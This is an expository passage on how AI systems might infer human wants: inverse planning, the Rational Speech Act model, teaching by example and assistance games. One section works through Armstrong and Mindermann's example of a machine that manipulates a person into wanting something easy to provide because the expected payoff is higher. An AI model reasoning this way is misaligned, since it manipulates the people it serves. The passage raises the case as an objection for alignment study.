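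The errors Hong and colleagues measured were much milder. In one test, ten people tried to land a spacecraft in a video game, and the observer had to infer where the landing pad was. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As they made the observer's model more like these players, the observer's estimate steadily improved. This is encouraging, though the pad's position is a single number, and the "human" in the test was a network trained to imitate all ten players at once.

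Skalse and Abate set a stricter standard. They give the observer unlimited data and require the inferred reward function to lead to exactly the right best policy, or to rank all policies in exactly the right order:

| The observer assumes | Finds the right best policy | Ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | Only if the assumption is exactly true | Can't guarantee it, even if the assumption is true |
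| Softmax choice | If the person's likeliest action is always the best one | If the person follows softmax, with any β |

So softmax is much more robust than a model of perfect choice. It tolerates a wrong β, and it can tolerate many strange patterns of error as long as people choose the best option more often than any other single option. The woman who watches television at midnight 73% of the time doesn't meet this condition if she really wants rest.

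Under any of the standard models of behaviour, an observer that assumes the wrong discount rate can infer the wrong values. Suppose a film tonight is worth 1 to a woman and a concert tomorrow is worth 1.5, but she halves the value of anything a day away, so tonight the concert counts for 0.75. An observer that correctly infers the 0.75 but thinks she discounts by only 10% a day will conclude that the concert is worth 0.83. If both were on the same evening, it would buy her a ticket to the film, although she would prefer the concert. Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred values are also not guaranteed to be right if the observer is wrong about how actions change the world, and that this holds for nearly any natural model of behaviour. They expect small errors of these kinds to do only small damage, but they don't prove it.

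They also show that even a correct model doesn't guarantee that the inferred reward function will work where actions have different effects. A robot that has learned what someone wants in one kitchen therefore needs further assumptions before it can apply this in another, such as that she cares about the drink and not about which buttons the robot presses.

### Better predictions, worse guesses about wants

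As with the woman who forgets her kettle, a model can predict someone accurately without revealing what she wants. The better of two predictors can even be the worse guide to her wants. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give a small example with nine observations. In kitchen terms, suppose we have watched a woman on nine mornings and later learned which drink she wanted. Two models agree that when she wants tea she goes to the kettle 2/3 of the time and to the fridge 1/3 of the time. They differ about coffee:

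| She goes to | Tea mornings | Coffee mornings | Model A, if she wants coffee | Model B, if she wants coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fridge | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Coffee machine | 0 | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A matches the coffee mornings perfectly. Given what she wanted, it assigns her nine actions a combined probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or 64/19,683. Model B assigns them (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵, or 16/19,683. Model A therefore predicts her actions better, giving them four times the probability that Model B does.

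We can also use each model to infer the drink from the action, starting with equal priors. The kettle always means tea and the coffee machine always means coffee, so only the three trips to the fridge are in doubt. Under Model A, a trip to the fridge is equally likely for either drink, so the probability of getting all three right is (1/2)³ = 0.125. Under Model B, a trip to the fridge means coffee with probability 2/3, so the probability is (1/3) × (2/3)² = 0.148. Model B is therefore better at inferring which drink she wants, even though it is worse at predicting what she does.

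The reversal here comes from the prior. She wanted coffee on six of the nine mornings, but the observer assumed half, and Model B's error happens to offset this. If the prior for coffee were 2/3, Model A would score 0.148 and Model B only 0.128. A reversal can also occur when the prior is accurate. A model could predict her behaviour better overall than other models because it predicts very well which hand she uses to open the fridge, yet be poor at predicting the few details that distinguish tea from coffee.

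In a more extreme case from the maze experiments, the version of Shah and colleagues' observer that predicted behaviour better inferred much worse rewards. The version that learned everything from scratch predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves in new mazes, compared with 64% for the version that began by assuming the planner was competent. But acting on the rewards inferred by the from-scratch version achieved only 3% of the best possible score, compared with 89% for the other version.

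### If there is no fixed reward function

The discussion so far has assumed that people have a reward function, even if it is hard to infer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that alignment research shouldn't treat preferences as basic. People's preferences change, some of them are antisocial, and they respond to reasons and social norms. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, including with AI systems, and hold them in layers, from passing wishes to long-term commitments. A system that fits itself to someone's preferences at one moment may therefore satisfy a passing wish and undermine a long-term commitment.

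In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods such as wine and chocolate. Perhaps each person had a true price in mind and the digits pushed her away from it, but it seems at least as plausible that she had no exact price until someone asked.

If wants can change, a machine that tries to satisfy them may also have a reason to change them. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example. Suppose that serving a person's present wants well is worth 10. The machine could instead manipulate her into wanting something very easy to provide, which would be worth 100 if the new want counted as hers and 8 if it didn't. If the machine gives the new want a 5% chance of counting, manipulation is worth 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 8 = 12.6, which is more than 10, so it manipulates her. More data about her behaviour wouldn't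 necessarily prevent this, because afterwards she would behave exactly like someone who wanted the new thing.

Defenders of value learning can partly answer the objection that preferences change, because a reward function can depend on a person's history and the time of day. For a cup of coffee, preferences are probably stable enough that the objection hardly matters. But allowing this dependence means that many more reward functions fit the same behaviour, and the formalism still doesn't determine whether the person's preferences at noon or at midnight should take priority.

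Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow norms suited to their social role, such as that of an assistant, instead of maximising anyone's preferences. This could settle the case of the woman who locks her television at midnight and then asks for it back, because a good assistant might keep to the arrangement she made in advance without deciding which of her preferences is the real one. But it would still have to work out whether she meant the lock to be binding or only a reminder, and the words she used when she set it would probably reveal more about this than a month of footage of her evenings.

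## How listeners work out what a speaker means

When the woman sets her television to lock at midnight, she might tell her assistant, "Don't unlock it, whatever I say later." Taken literally, her instruction applies even if she needs to see a flood warning, but she almost certainly doesn't mean it to.

*Sentence meaning* is what the words mean under the conventions of a language. *Speaker meaning* is what a person intends to convey by saying them on a particular occasion. *Pragmatics* is the study of how listeners get from sentence meaning to speaker meaning. Linguists used to treat it as a wastebasket for whatever their theories of grammar and word meaning couldn't explain. They now have a mathematical model of it that works much like inverse planning.

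### Grice's maxims

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that listeners can do this because conversation is cooperative. His *cooperative principle* holds that people try to make their contributions suit the purpose of the conversation. He spelled this out in four *maxims*, which apply to instructions as well as statements:

- *Quantity*: say as much as the listener needs and no more. Someone who says "Water the plants in the hall" probably wants you to leave the ones in the kitchen alone.
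- *Quality*: say only what you believe and have evidence for. If she says "Use the brass key for the shed", you can assume she has some reason to think it fits.
- *Relation*: be relevant. "Lay the table. The Khans are coming" means that you should lay places for the Khans.
- *Manner*: be clear, brief and orderly. "Add the eggs and whisk the mixture" means that you should do it in that order.

The maxims describe what listeners expect, so a speaker can also convey something by obviously breaking one. If a manager looks at her full calendar and sighs, "By all means, book another meeting," she doesn't want one. An assistant that assumes she is still cooperating will look for a meaning that makes sense of the remark, and won't book the meeting.

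In linguistics, the standard example of an *implicature*, which a speaker conveys without saying it, is the step from "some" to "not all". Suppose an assistant is about to send out a batch of invoices and its user says, "I've checked some of them." Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, sets out the traditional account of the listener's reasoning, which in this case would go:

1. She said "some", although "all" would have been relevant and more informative.
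2. If she knew that she had checked them all, she would have said so.
3. She knows whether she has checked them all.
4. So she hasn't.

If any of the first three steps fails, the conclusion doesn't follow. In the traditional account, each step is true or false, so a listener either draws the implicature or doesn't. Degen points out that in experiments people vary a lot in how likely they are to read "some" as "not all", which is hard to explain with this account.

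Goodman and Frank (2016) note in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* that implicatures are usually *cancellable*, meaning that the speaker can take them back without contradicting herself. "Delete some of these photos" suggests that the listener should keep the rest. But the speaker can add "or all of them, if you need the space" and the instruction still makes sense. She can't take back the literal meaning, because "Delete some of these photos, but don't delete any" is a contradiction. An assistant should therefore treat an implicature as a good guess that later remarks can overturn.

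### Can you pass the salt?

Someone who asks "Can you pass the salt?" at dinner wants the salt, although she has literally asked only whether the listener is able to pass it. *Introducing the Rational Speech Act framework* explains that the listener can infer this because she probably already knows he can pass the salt. A "yes" would therefore be no use to her, so he considers what else she might be trying to achieve.

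In 1975, the philosopher John Searle observed that speakers often make these *indirect requests* by asking about something that must be true before the listener can comply, such as whether the listener can reach the salt. Convention also matters, since "Are you able to pass the salt?" sounds much more like a real question than "Can you pass the salt?", even though the two have the same literal meaning.

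If a user asks an assistant "Can you email this to Priya?" and it just says "Yes", it has missed the request by answering only the literal question. But a new user who shows it a handwritten page and asks "Can you read handwriting?" may want to know whether it can. The two questions have the same form and differ mostly in how much the speaker already knows about what the assistant can do. A listener therefore has to estimate the speaker's beliefs to interpret her words, just as the observer had to estimate the hungry student's beliefs to interpret his walk.

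### Relevance theory

In 1986, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson proposed replacing Grice's four maxims with one principle. In their *relevance theory*, a remark's relevance increases with the useful conclusions the listener can draw from it and decreases with the effort needed to process it. A speaker implies, just by speaking, that her remark is worth the effort. The listener tries interpretations in the order they come to mind and stops at the first one that is relevant enough.

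The first interpretation of "Get the door" to come to a listener's mind depends on the situation. If the bell has just rung, he will think the speaker wants him to open the door. If she is carrying a tray, he will think she wants him to hold it open, and if there is a draught, to shut it. He doesn't have to check whether she has broken a maxim. Sperber and Wilson also think that listeners must infer much of what a speaker says outright, such as which door she means, and not only what she implies.

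The idea that listeners stop at the first good interpretation fits the evidence that people avoid unnecessary mental effort. Critics object that nobody can measure relevance in this sense, so the theory leaves unclear exactly when an interpretation is relevant enough. The linguist Stephen Levinson also doubts that one principle can explain so many different kinds of inference.

### The Rational Speech Act model

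The *Rational Speech Act model* is a mathematical version of Grice's idea that researchers can test against people's answers. It has three parts, each built on the one before.

The *literal listener* uses only the conventional meaning of an utterance. He rules out every state of the world in which the utterance *u* is false and keeps his prior beliefs about the rest:

L₀(m | u) ∝ P(m) if *u* is true in state *m*, and 0 otherwise

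The *speaker* knows the true state and wants the literal listener to believe in it. She chooses among the things she could say by the softmax rule:

S(u | m) ∝ exp(β × [ln L₀(m | u) − cost(u)])

The logarithm measures how informative the utterance is, since it is larger when the utterance would make the literal listener more confident of the truth. The cost represents the effort of saying it. β is the same rationality parameter as before, though linguists usually call it alpha.

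The *pragmatic listener* applies Bayes' rule to this speaker. He asks which state would have led her to say what she said:

L₁(m | u) ∝ S(u | m) × P(m)

This is inverse planning with an utterance as the action. In the invoice example, suppose it is equally likely that the user has checked some but not all of the invoices or that she has checked them all. She can say "some" or "all", and neither takes any effort to say.

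"Some" is literally true in both states, so the literal listener who hears it gives each state a probability of 1/2. "All" is true in only one, so hearing it makes him certain of that state.

If she has checked only some of the invoices, "all" is false and she must say "some". If she has checked them all, the literal listener assigns the truth a probability of 1 after hearing "all" and 1/2 after hearing "some". Since exp(β × ln p) equals p^β, she says "some" with probability (1/2)^β / (1 + (1/2)^β), which is 1/3 when β = 1 and 1/17 when β = 4.

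The pragmatic listener hears "some" and compares the two states:

P(not all | "some"), β = 1: 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4

P(not all | "some"), β = 4: 1 / (1 + 1/17) = 17/18

A listener who hears "some" can infer "not all", even though the literal meaning of "some" doesn't exclude "all". This implicature is stronger if the listener thinks the speaker chooses her words carefully.

Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, show that the speaker's formula reproduces three of Grice's maxims. It gives false utterances a probability of zero (Quality), gives informative utterances higher probability (Quantity), and includes a cost term (Manner).

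### What the listener already knows

The model represents the remaining maxim, Relation, through the topic of conversation. Suppose the assistant had asked, "Have you checked any of the invoices?" Both "some" and "all" answer this completely, so a speaker who cares only about answering it will choose between them at random when both are true. The pragmatic listener then gives "not all" a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/2), or 2/3, however high β is. If the assistant had asked, "Have you checked all of them?", the probability would be 3/4 or 17/18, as before. Degen cites several experiments in which people draw the implicature more readily when the question makes "all" relevant.

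"Some" should also suggest "not all" more strongly when there are more invoices. Suppose the user is equally likely to have checked any number from one to the whole batch. With β = 1, hearing "some" reduces the probability that she has checked them all from 33% to 11% if there are three invoices, and from 10% to 1% if there are ten. "Some" leaves ten possibilities open in the larger batch and only three in the smaller one, so a helpful speaker who has checked all ten has more reason to avoid it. Degen wrote in 2023 that nobody seemed to have tested this prediction in detail.

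Prior beliefs can outweigh the implicature. Say the user checks all the invoices nine times out of ten, and the literal listener she imagines still treats the two states as equally likely. With β = 1, "some" then raises the probability of "not all" only from 10% to 25%, so the listener still thinks she probably checked them all.

People's expectations affect their reading of "some" less than this formula predicts. In a 2015 study, Degen and her colleagues suggested that a surprising remark makes listeners doubt their expectations. Marbles thrown into a pool nearly always sink, so a listener might be 99% sure that all of them did. Under the basic model with β = 1, hearing "Some of the marbles sank" should leave him 97% sure. Now suppose he also starts with a 10% suspicion that something strange is going on, in which case "all" and "not all" are equally likely. Hearing "some" then raises his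 suspicion to 18% and the probability that some marbles floated to 16%. People's answers fit a model of this kind, both on what had happened and on whether the situation was normal. An assistant could use the same reasoning when a user's remark makes no sense under its assumptions, since those assumptions may be wrong.

### Blue squares and blue circles

The best-known test of the model is a guessing game with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker wants to point out one of them and may use only one word. She says "blue", and the listener has to guess which object she means.

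Two objects are blue, so a literal listener who hears "blue" is undecided. But a speaker who meant the blue circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else. With β = 1, she would say "circle" 2/3 of the time and "blue" 1/3 of the time. If she meant the blue square, "blue" and "square" would be equally good, so she would say each half the time. The pragmatic listener therefore gives the blue square a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3), or 60%.

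Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, ran this game online with many sets of objects. One group of people played the speaker and bet on which word they would use. A second group learned that a speaker had used a word they didn't know, and bet on which object she meant. Their bets measured how much each object stood out, and supplied the model's prior. A third group heard a real word, such as "blue", and bet on which object the speaker meant.

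The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the speakers' bets and 0.99 with the listeners'. Some of the listener predictions were trivial, because the word fitted only one object or didn't fit the object in question. Without those, the listener correlation was 0.87. In *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012), Frank and Goodman report that each of the 745 participants saw a single set of objects. They also show that in this game the speaker's formula reduces to the size principle from concept learning, so the speaker's chance of using a word is inversely proportional to the number of objects it fits.

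Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* that these correlations are not strong evidence that listeners reason about speakers. In about a third of the original study's items, the word's literal meaning fit only one object. In about 40%, reasoning about the speaker could not resolve the ambiguity. Reasoning of the blue-square kind would favour one object in only about 17% of the items.

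Sikos and colleagues compared the Rational Speech Act model with a simpler model of a literal listener, which accounts for what the words mean and which objects stand out, but not for what else the speaker might have said. Across three experiments, the Rational Speech Act model fitted people's answers well, but no better than the simpler model did. Although the people playing speakers chose informative words, those playing listeners rarely took advantage of this.

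Part of the reason may be that the game is so artificial. Each participant made one choice on a web page, with no real speaker to understand. But Sikos and colleagues tested in their third experiment whether more engaged listeners would reason more, and they still found only modest signs of pragmatic reasoning overall. The model also often predicts a small effect. In the example above, the predictions for the two listeners are 50% and 60%, a difference that a strong prior preference for one object could easily hide. The 2012 experiment therefore supports the model of the speaker much better than the model of the listener.

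### Three letters

Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) ran a more demanding test in *Knowledge and Implicature*. In their scenario, Laura has received three letters, and letters to her company almost always contain cheques. She phones to say how many of the letters she has looked at and that some of them have cheques inside. Participants had to judge how many of the three contain cheques.

If she has looked at all three letters, "some" suggests "not all", because she would have said "all" if it were true. If she has looked at only two, she can't honestly say "all" even if both contained cheques, so the listener learns little from her not saying it. A literal listener would interpret "some" the same way however many letters she had opened. So this experiment can distinguish the two kinds of listener, which the game with the blue objects mostly couldn't.

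Fifty people divided $100 among the possible answers before and after hearing from Laura. When she had looked at all three letters, they bet much less on three cheques than on two. When she had looked at only one or two letters, this difference disappeared, as the model predicts.

Some participants didn't accept that Laura was ignorant, perhaps because she might have found out another way. When she had looked at two letters, participants bet an average of $35 out of $100 that she knew the exact number. For this comparison, Goodman and Stuhlmüller kept only the answers of people who were fairly sure that she knew, or didn't know, as the researchers had intended. That left 44 answers for three letters, 29 for two and 32 for one. Dropping so many answers makes the result less reliable, but they included the dropped answers when measuring how closely the model matched people's bets, and they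 report a good fit.

A second experiment used number words. Suppose Laura has looked at two of three letters and says that one of them has a cheque inside. She would have said "two" if both had contained cheques, so the total can't be three. But the unopened letter may contain a cheque, so the total could be one or two. Accordingly, people bet more money on one cheque than on three, but not more on one than on two. This is hard to explain if they were applying a fixed rule that "one" means "exactly one".

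Assistants often hear from people who have seen only part of a situation. If an engineer says halfway through a test run that some tests are failing, the assistant shouldn't conclude that the rest will pass.

### Kindness and exaggeration

The speaker in the basic model only wants to inform. Real speakers have other aims, and a listener who ignores them will misunderstand a lot of ordinary talk. (When someone gives an instruction, for instance, she may care less about what the listener believes than about how well his actions turn out.) Goodman and Frank describe a version of the model in which the listener infers the speaker's aim *g* together with the state of the world:

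L₁(m, g | u) ∝ S(u | m, g) × P(m) × P(g)

One such aim is kindness. Suppose a woman reads a colleague's draft, which is equally likely to be good or weak. She can call it "excellent" (true only of a good draft), "weak" (true only of a weak one) or "fine" (literally true of both). If she only wants to inform, she says "fine" a third of the time whether the draft is good or weak (with β = 1), so her colleague learns nothing about its quality from that word.

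Now suppose she also wants the writer to feel good. An utterance's utility rises by 2 if it would convince him that the draft is good, rises by 1 if it would leave him undecided, and doesn't change if it would convince him that the draft is weak. She then says "fine" about 58% of weak drafts and 16% of good ones. A writer who knows that she is kind should be 79% sure that "fine" means the draft is weak. The same reasoning explains why a tactful colleague's "You might want to look at the second paragraph again" is often an instruction to rewrite it.

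Listeners interpret exaggeration in a similar way. If a friend complains that her electric kettle cost a thousand dollars, we don't believe the number, but we conclude that she thinks she paid too much. Goodman and Frank explain this by supposing that the listener is unsure whether she is talking about the price or her feelings.

Suppose that one kettle in a thousand costs $1,000 and the rest cost $50. Ninety percent of buyers who paid $1,000 resent the price, compared with 10% of those who paid $50. The friend is equally likely to be conveying the price or her feelings, and β = 2. If she is conveying the price, she gives the true figure. If she is conveying her feelings, she says whichever price would best convey them to a literal listener, so a resentful buyer will usually say "a thousand dollars" even if she paid $50.

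A pragmatic listener who hears "a thousand dollars" is then 98% sure that the speaker paid $50 and 90% sure that she resents it, while a literal listener believes she paid $1,000. An assistant should likewise interpret "I've told you a thousand times to back up the database" as frustration at having to repeat the request, rather than as a count of how often the user has made it.

Goodman and Frank report that such models explain nearly all the explainable variation in how people interpret exaggeration, irony and simple metaphors. That is impressive, but Jones and Love's complaint about Bayesian models also applies, because almost any reading of "fine" would make sense if the speaker had a suitable aim.

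### Do people really think this way?

In the model, a listener thinks about a speaker who is thinking about a simpler listener. We can extend this chain by adding a speaker who thinks about the pragmatic listener, then a listener who thinks about that speaker, and so on. With the invoices and β = 1, the probability of "not all" rises from 3/4 to 5/6 after one more round and to 7/8 after another.

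A listener who reasons for a single round but assumes that β = 2 also arrives at 5/6. So if a participant's answers match 5/6, an experimenter can't tell from this example whether the participant reasons for more than one round or thinks speakers are more careful.

More complicated games can distinguish between the two explanations, and their results suggest that few people reason deeply. Goodman and Frank describe several experiments in which participants did no better than chance when the answer required extra rounds of reasoning. In a later study, about 15% of participants showed some sign of deeper reasoning.

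Defenders of the model can reply that it is a theory at Marr's computational level, so people might reach the same interpretations by habit or some other shortcut. People would need shortcuts anyway, because exact Bayesian inference takes far too long when there are many possible meanings. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't address the finding by Sikos and colleagues that listeners often failed to reach the pragmatic interpretation at all.

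Speakers depart from the model too. They work under time pressure, make mistakes and often forget what the listener doesn't know. They also say more than they need to. Suppose a woman has to tell a listener which of three faces is her friend's. One has a hat and glasses, one has only glasses and one has neither. If her only choices are "My friend has glasses" and "My friend has a hat", people take "glasses" to mean the face with only glasses. But when speakers choose their own words, they often say "glasses and no hat". Goodman and Frank suggest that this may be sensible, since the speaker can't be sure that her listener will draw the inference. People who give instructions to machines have at least as much reason to be explicit.

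Young children seem to make some inferences about what a speaker means but not others. In one experiment, most five-year-olds agreed that "some of the horses jumped over the fence" when all three had jumped, a description adults tend to reject. Yet three-year-olds show signs of succeeding at the game with the faces. Goodman and Frank favour the explanation that young children can reason about speakers but don't readily think of "all" as something the speaker could have said instead of "some". On this account, the game would be easier because children can see the alternatives.

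### What else could she have said?

Adults also need the right alternatives, meaning the other things the speaker could have said, and the model doesn't provide them. Degen writes that it "simply is not a theory of alternatives," so the researcher has to choose them, and this choice can determine the result.

Suppose the user with the invoices can also say "some but not all". If she has checked only some of them, this phrase identifies the truth exactly, so with β = 1 she says it 2/3 of the time and plain "some" 1/3 of the time. If she has checked them all, she also says "some" 1/3 of the time. A pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore assigns probability 1/2 to each case, and the implicature disappears.

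The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the utility of the longer phrase. If the penalty for saying "some but not all" is 1 unit of utility, the probability of "not all" rises to 63% with β = 1 and to 93% with β = 4. Separate evidence supports using such penalties. In one experiment, researchers varied how quickly the speaker could type different messages on an on-screen keyboard, and listeners' interpretations changed as the model predicted. But the size of the penalty is another number the researcher has to choose.

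Experiments can also show which alternatives people have in mind. "Some" sounds less natural as a description of two or three objects when "two" and "three" are available. Researchers who fitted the model to people's answers with different lists of alternatives found that including number words and "few" was justified, although the traditional theory contrasts "some" only with "all". Degen regards it as an advantage that the model doesn't specify the alternatives, because researchers can then compare such lists. It is more of a burden for engineers, who can't write out in advance everything a user might have said. If a user says "Tidy up the old files", it may matter that she didn't say "delete", but only a listener who considers "delete" as an alternative will notice.

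Language models can write such lists on the spot. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) use them this way in SAGE, a system described in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression alternatives*. SAGE has three kinds of component. *Proposers* are language models that generate alternative phrases or interpretations. *Evaluators*, usually also language models, judge these alternatives, for example by deciding whether a phrase is true of an object. *Selectors* are ordinary programs that follow the steps of a theory of communication.

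In one of their three studies, the system had to describe a target so that a listener could distinguish it from other things. If the target is a blue mug next to a red mug and a blue bowl, the proposer might begin with "the mug". The evaluator finds that this is false of the bowl but true of the red mug, so the phrase excludes only half of the competitors. The selector then sends it back for more detail, and the proposer produces "the blue mug", which excludes both. The system stops once it finds a phrase that works, or after five rounds.

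The other two studies dealt with interpretation. One examined how an unusual phrase suggests an unusual event, as when "She caused the car to stop" suggests that she used something other than the brake pedal. The other covered various implicatures, and its system generated possible interpretations and judged which of Grice's maxims the speaker might have been breaking. None of the three systems used the Rational Speech Act formulas, but all three likewise needed a list of alternatives.

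The systems were accurate and often beat simpler methods. The language models were good at proposing alternatives but less dependable as evaluators, because their intuitive judgements were better than their judgements of the formal quantities that theories of pragmatics require. An assistant built like this would probably take into account that the user could have said "delete", but it might still misjudge how much to infer from her saying "tidy up".

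## Teaching by example, and how a learner should read it

People also convey what they want by showing it. A woman putting milk away normally opens the fridge, drops the carton in and moves on. If her new household robot is watching, she may hold the carton up, open the door slowly and set the milk on a particular shelf. The robot is then in much the same position as someone listening to her. It can treat her movements simply as an ordinary attempt to put milk away, or it can try to infer why she chose these movements and not others.

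Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, describe a father who ties his daughter's shoes while she learns how. He goes slowly, exaggerates the loops and repeats the hard part. They call an action *instrumental* if it aims to change the world and *belief-directed* if it aims to change what an observer believes. The father's action is both, since he wants the shoes tied and wants his daughter to learn to tie them. Behaviour is *pedagogic* when someone chooses it partly for what it will teach an observer. A literal observer interprets a demonstration as if it weren't meant to teach, while a pragmatic observer takes into account that it may be.

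### Choosing examples for a learner

The size principle from concept learning assumes examples are drawn at random from the concept, but teachers don't pick at random. The examples 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202 are equally likely as random draws from the even numbers, yet a good teacher wouldn't use the first to explain what an even number is.

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe teaching with two equations. The teacher knows the right hypothesis *h* and chooses the data *d*, meaning the examples:

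P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

In the first equation, the teacher favours examples that would make the learner believe the truth. The number α sets how strongly she favours them, as β does in the softmax choice rule. The second equation is Bayes' rule for a learner who knows that the teacher chooses examples this way.

Each equation depends on the other. One way to solve them is to start with a learner who thinks the examples are random, work out how a teacher would teach that learner, and then work out how a learner would interpret that teacher. Repeating these two steps until nothing changes gives a *fixed point*.

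Suppose a toy squeaks, and there is an even chance that it also lights up. The teacher can show the squeak alone or, if there is a light, both functions. Not showing the light is like not saying "all" about the invoices, so with α = 1 the numbers are the same as in that example. After one round of reasoning about the teacher's choice, a child who sees only the squeak assigns a probability of 3/4 to there being no light. Further rounds raise this to 5/6, then 7/8, and eventually toward 1. At that fixed point, the teacher always shows everything the toy does, and the child is certain that it does nothing beyond what was shown.

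Shafto and colleagues tested only where this reasoning ends up, and don't claim that people go through these rounds in their heads. In one experiment, students taught the position of a rectangle on a board by marking two points, each inside or outside it. After adjusting for area, 87% of the inside points were in the corners and 97% of the outside points were close to the rectangle's edge. Other students guessed a rectangle from marked points. Those who believed a teacher had chosen two inside points tended to draw a rectangle with the points in its corners, but those who had picked the points themselves did not. With one point inside and one outside, however, learners put the inside point in a corner more often than chance only if they had previously played the teacher.

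In another experiment, 28 people saw 27 lines of varying length and each picked three to teach someone the whole range. Nearly half picked one short, one medium and one long line, as the model predicts. Random draws would usually produce three medium lines, so this is good evidence against random choice, but more than half of the participants taught in some other way.

### The toy with four functions

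Preschool children seem to draw the inference about the squeaking toy. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 of them a toy built from coloured pipes, which could squeak, light up, play notes and show a reversed reflection. The experimenter introduced the toy to each child in one of four ways, then left the child to play.

| What the child saw first | Kinds of action the child tried | Other functions found, out of 3 |
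|---|---|---|
| The experimenter taught the squeak | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| She taught it, then broke off to do something else | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| She seemed to discover it by accident | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| She showed no function | 6.2 | 1.2 |

Children who had received the full lesson explored least. The second row is the most informative because these children heard the same words and saw the same demonstration. The only difference was that they had reason to think the teacher might have shown them more.

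In a second experiment with 64 children, some overheard the lesson instead of receiving it. Those who overheard the experimenter teaching another child explored little, finding an average of 0.75 other functions, while those who overheard her teaching an adult found 1.31. Bonawitz and colleagues explain that a teacher chooses examples to suit what her pupil already knows, so a lesson for an adult may leave out things a child would need. The children may also have paid less attention to a lesson for a parent, although they were equally likely to learn the squeak.

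Teaching doesn't always narrow exploration. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* reports that preschoolers tried fewer actions and found fewer functions only when the instruction came with a demonstration. This fits the equations, since a child who has seen no example can't infer anything from what the teacher left out.

Bonawitz and colleagues call the children's inference rational, but it was wrong because the toy had three more functions and the experimenter knew about them. A robot that reads people this way could make the same mistake. If a woman shows it how to put plates in the bottom rack of the dishwasher, then stops because her phone rings, the robot may conclude that nothing belongs in the top rack.

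### Doing and showing

In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) extended the theory from examples to sequences of actions. In their model, a teacher considers what a literal observer would infer from each path she could take, then favours the paths that would lead the observer to the right reward function.

In their main experiment, people moved across a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), so there were eight possible reward functions. Half the participants only collected points. The other half did the same, but knew that another person would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that the watcher's points would be added to the participant's bonus.

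People who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while those showing it took detours that earned them nothing on their own grid. They stepped on several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and sometimes walked back and forth between two safe colours.

A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the reward functions more accurately from the showing paths than from the doing paths. The algorithm was a literal observer, meaning that it treated every path as only an attempt to score points. So a person's efforts to teach can help even an algorithm that doesn't take them into account.

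### Assistance games

These teachers were paid for what their pupils did, which gave them a reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a person with a helpful robot has the same kind of reason. They define what researchers now usually call an *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine share the person's reward function but only the person knows it. The game consists of:

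- a set of states the world can be in, and a rule for how actions change them
- a set of actions for the person and another for the robot
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ that only the person sees
- a prior over the starting state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor γ, which sets how much future rewards count

Since the reward is hers, a robot that learns from her behaviour that she likes coffee will bring her some rather than want coffee for itself. The robot's work counts towards her reward, so she has a reason to teach it even though the game has no separate reward for teaching.

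Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. While a robot watches, a woman can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Say θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that assumes she is working alone would conclude from two staples that θ is below 0.5, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but the robot will conclude that she likes both equally and make 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

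When both players act optimally, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. Two staples lead to 92 staples in total, worth 92 × (1 − θ), while one of each leads to 51 of both, worth 51. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people demonstrate a task by doing it as well as they can, but here a woman who understands the robot will break that assumption because doing so benefits her.

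### The pragmatic-pedagogic solution

Even if we find the best pair of policies for an assistance game, a real person may not follow her half. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' method assumes that the two players can agree on their policies before the game begins. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) replaces this ideal partner with a person who follows the softmax choice rule.

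Their solution revolves around a number, Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ). This is the total reward the pair can expect if the world is in state *s*, the robot's current beliefs about θ are *b*, and the two players now take the actions a_H and a_R. Four rules then have to hold together:

1. The person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q). Because Q counts future rewards, and these depend on what the robot believes, she tends to choose actions that teach it something useful.
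2. The robot updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the first rule as the likelihood. It therefore interprets her actions as those of someone who knows that it is learning.
3. The robot takes the action with the highest Q, averaged over its beliefs about θ and over what she might do.
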